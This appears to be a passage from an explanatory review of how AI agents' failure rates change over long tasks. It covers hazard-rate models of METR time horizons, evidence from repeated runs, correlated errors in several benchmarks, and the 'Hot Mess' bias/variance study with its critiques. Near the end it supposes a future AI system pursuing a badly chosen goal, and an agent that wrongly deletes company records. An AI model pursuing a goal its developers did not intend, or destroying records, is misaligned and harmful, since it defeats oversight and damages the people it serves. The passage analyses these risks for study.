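λ sets the time scale, and k sets how the hazard rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, with most near 0.6, and was 0.37 for humans.

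The difference matters most when tasks require high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard rate implies a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. A Weibull curve with k at 0.6 implies a 99% horizon of only about 3 seconds. METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord concluded that these horizons are very uncertain.

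### Repeating the same task

A falling hazard rate across many tasks does not show that the rate falls within any of them. The forecaster with even odds saw a falling hazard rate although each possible system had a constant one. Similarly, if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average over all tasks will look like a falling hazard rate, because the long tasks that an agent completes will mostly be the easier ones. Ord pointed this out in a footnote in 2025.

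Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's type of curve can never rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task, and that it can rule out a constant hazard rate only if the curve is steep enough. Better measurements of the same curve would not help, but repeated runs of the same task might.

If a task t minutes long has a constant hazard rate of r per minute, an agent completes it with probability e^(−rt). Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2rt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This also holds for the average across tasks if the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The 50% horizon for two successes in a row should then be half the single-run horizon, and the horizon for four should be a quarter of it. A hazard rate that falls during the task would make these horizons shorter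 still.

Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría made this comparison for four runs and found that horizons were shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4, rather than 4. This suggests that the hazard rate rises during a task. Zhao's own analysis of pairs of runs also suggests a rising rate for the five most capable models in METR's earlier data. No model in the main analysis showed clear evidence of a falling rate.

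The evidence for a rising hazard rate is weaker in METR's newer data. When Zhao compared only runs that started at different times, three of the five most capable models that could be tested showed a rising rate. When the comparison included all runs on tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated, none of ten models did. Zhao's method also assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for. A server problem that spoiled several runs at once could make the agent's results look more consistent than they are and push the estimate towards a rising rate.

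Even if the finding is correct, it has two possible explanations. Mistakes may build up as an agent works, making it more likely to fail. Or long tasks may be harder for agents than the time humans take would suggest, even if the chance of failure doesn't change during the task. METR's data cannot separate these explanations because each task has only one length. Running shorter and longer versions of the same task could separate them.

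In arithmetic, researchers can see each step. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested language models on adding long numbers, typically with about 75 digits. On problems with exactly 15 carries of a certain kind, it counted how many of those carries a model got right before first getting one wrong. For several models, the results matched a constant and independent chance of error at each carry, although some were less likely to fail at the last one. A constant hazard rate can therefore describe one repetitive job well, even if another model fits METR's mixture of tasks better.

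### Failures that repeat

Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails by chance or has a lasting weakness on particular tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 19.3% of individual runs passed, and 13.8% of five-run sequences passed on all five runs. If each run had had the same independent 19.3% chance of passing, only about 1 sequence in 3,700 would have passed on all five. Most of the uncertainty was about which tasks the agent could do. Chance still mattered for some tasks, since the agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

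Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern in METR's data. A model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the results were independent.

*MortarBench* (2026) tests AI models on mortgage applications, with two sets of documents for each question. A Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to answer wrongly with one set if it had answered wrongly, rather than correctly, with the other. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a Mistral model. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than random variation.

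The ratio alone does not support such a strong conclusion. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of error on the hardest tenth of questions and a 1% chance on the rest, with every answer an independent draw. An error on one version of a question is then about 12 times as likely after an error on the other version as after a correct answer, because the first error shows that the question is probably hard. Yet the model has no fixed false belief about the hard questions and gets them right half the time.

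Evidence that a model repeats the same wrong answer is more convincing. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models to follow paths in pictures and give a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Unrelated errors would rarely match, because there are so many possible sequences. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) studied a model that reads text from images. When the model misread the same piece of text twice, it produced the same wrong text 98.9% of the time, compared with 45.6% in a simulation with independent errors.

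### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is inconsistent. They divided it into

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging many answers to the same question. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Jiménez and colleagues applied a similar formula to networks from different training runs, but here the weights are fixed and the variation comes from sampling and, in some tests, from changing the examples in the prompt. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

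Two imaginary models each answer nine of ten questions correctly on average. The consistent model always misses the same question and gets the other nine right. The inconsistent model has a 90% chance of getting each question right on every attempt. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected squared error on a question with success probability p is 1−p, of which p(1−p) is variance. Error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance, is therefore 0% for the consistent model and 90% for the inconsistent one.

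Someone who asks each of the ten questions once should expect one error from either model. If they instead pick one question at random and ask it 20 times, they have a 10% chance of seeing at least one error from the consistent model and an 88% chance from the inconsistent one. Forecasting failures over many uses therefore requires knowing both the error rate and how consistently the model fails on the same questions.

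The researchers tested several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The share of the error that came from inconsistency grew with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer answers to the same question were also more inconsistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate, so the growth was not only due to harder questions needing more thought.

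In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of errors that were inconsistent stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, so a rise in that share does not necessarily mean a rise in the number of inconsistent errors.

Averaging several answers reduces inconsistent errors but not consistent ones. In a test with o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and the bias did not change. An agent often cannot average over several attempts, because it cannot undo a payment or a file deletion and try again.

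Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of future AI systems on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics thought this went too far. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence", which differ. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's measure of incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

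The objection about meaning is serious because an agent can vary its actions and still pursue one goal. A burglar who tries a different window each night is still consistently trying to break in. The tests also had known right answers, and the researchers thought there was no important mismatch between what training rewarded and what the developers intended. They say that where such a mismatch exists, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. The measurements are good evidence about how these models fail on long tasks with clear answers, but much weaker evidence that a future system with a badly chosen goal would fail inconsistently.

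Inconsistent failures can be as severe as consistent ones. An agent that wrongly deletes a company's records in one run out of 100, at random, would pass a single test 99% of the time. Over 500 independent runs, there is a more than 99% chance that it would delete them at least once.
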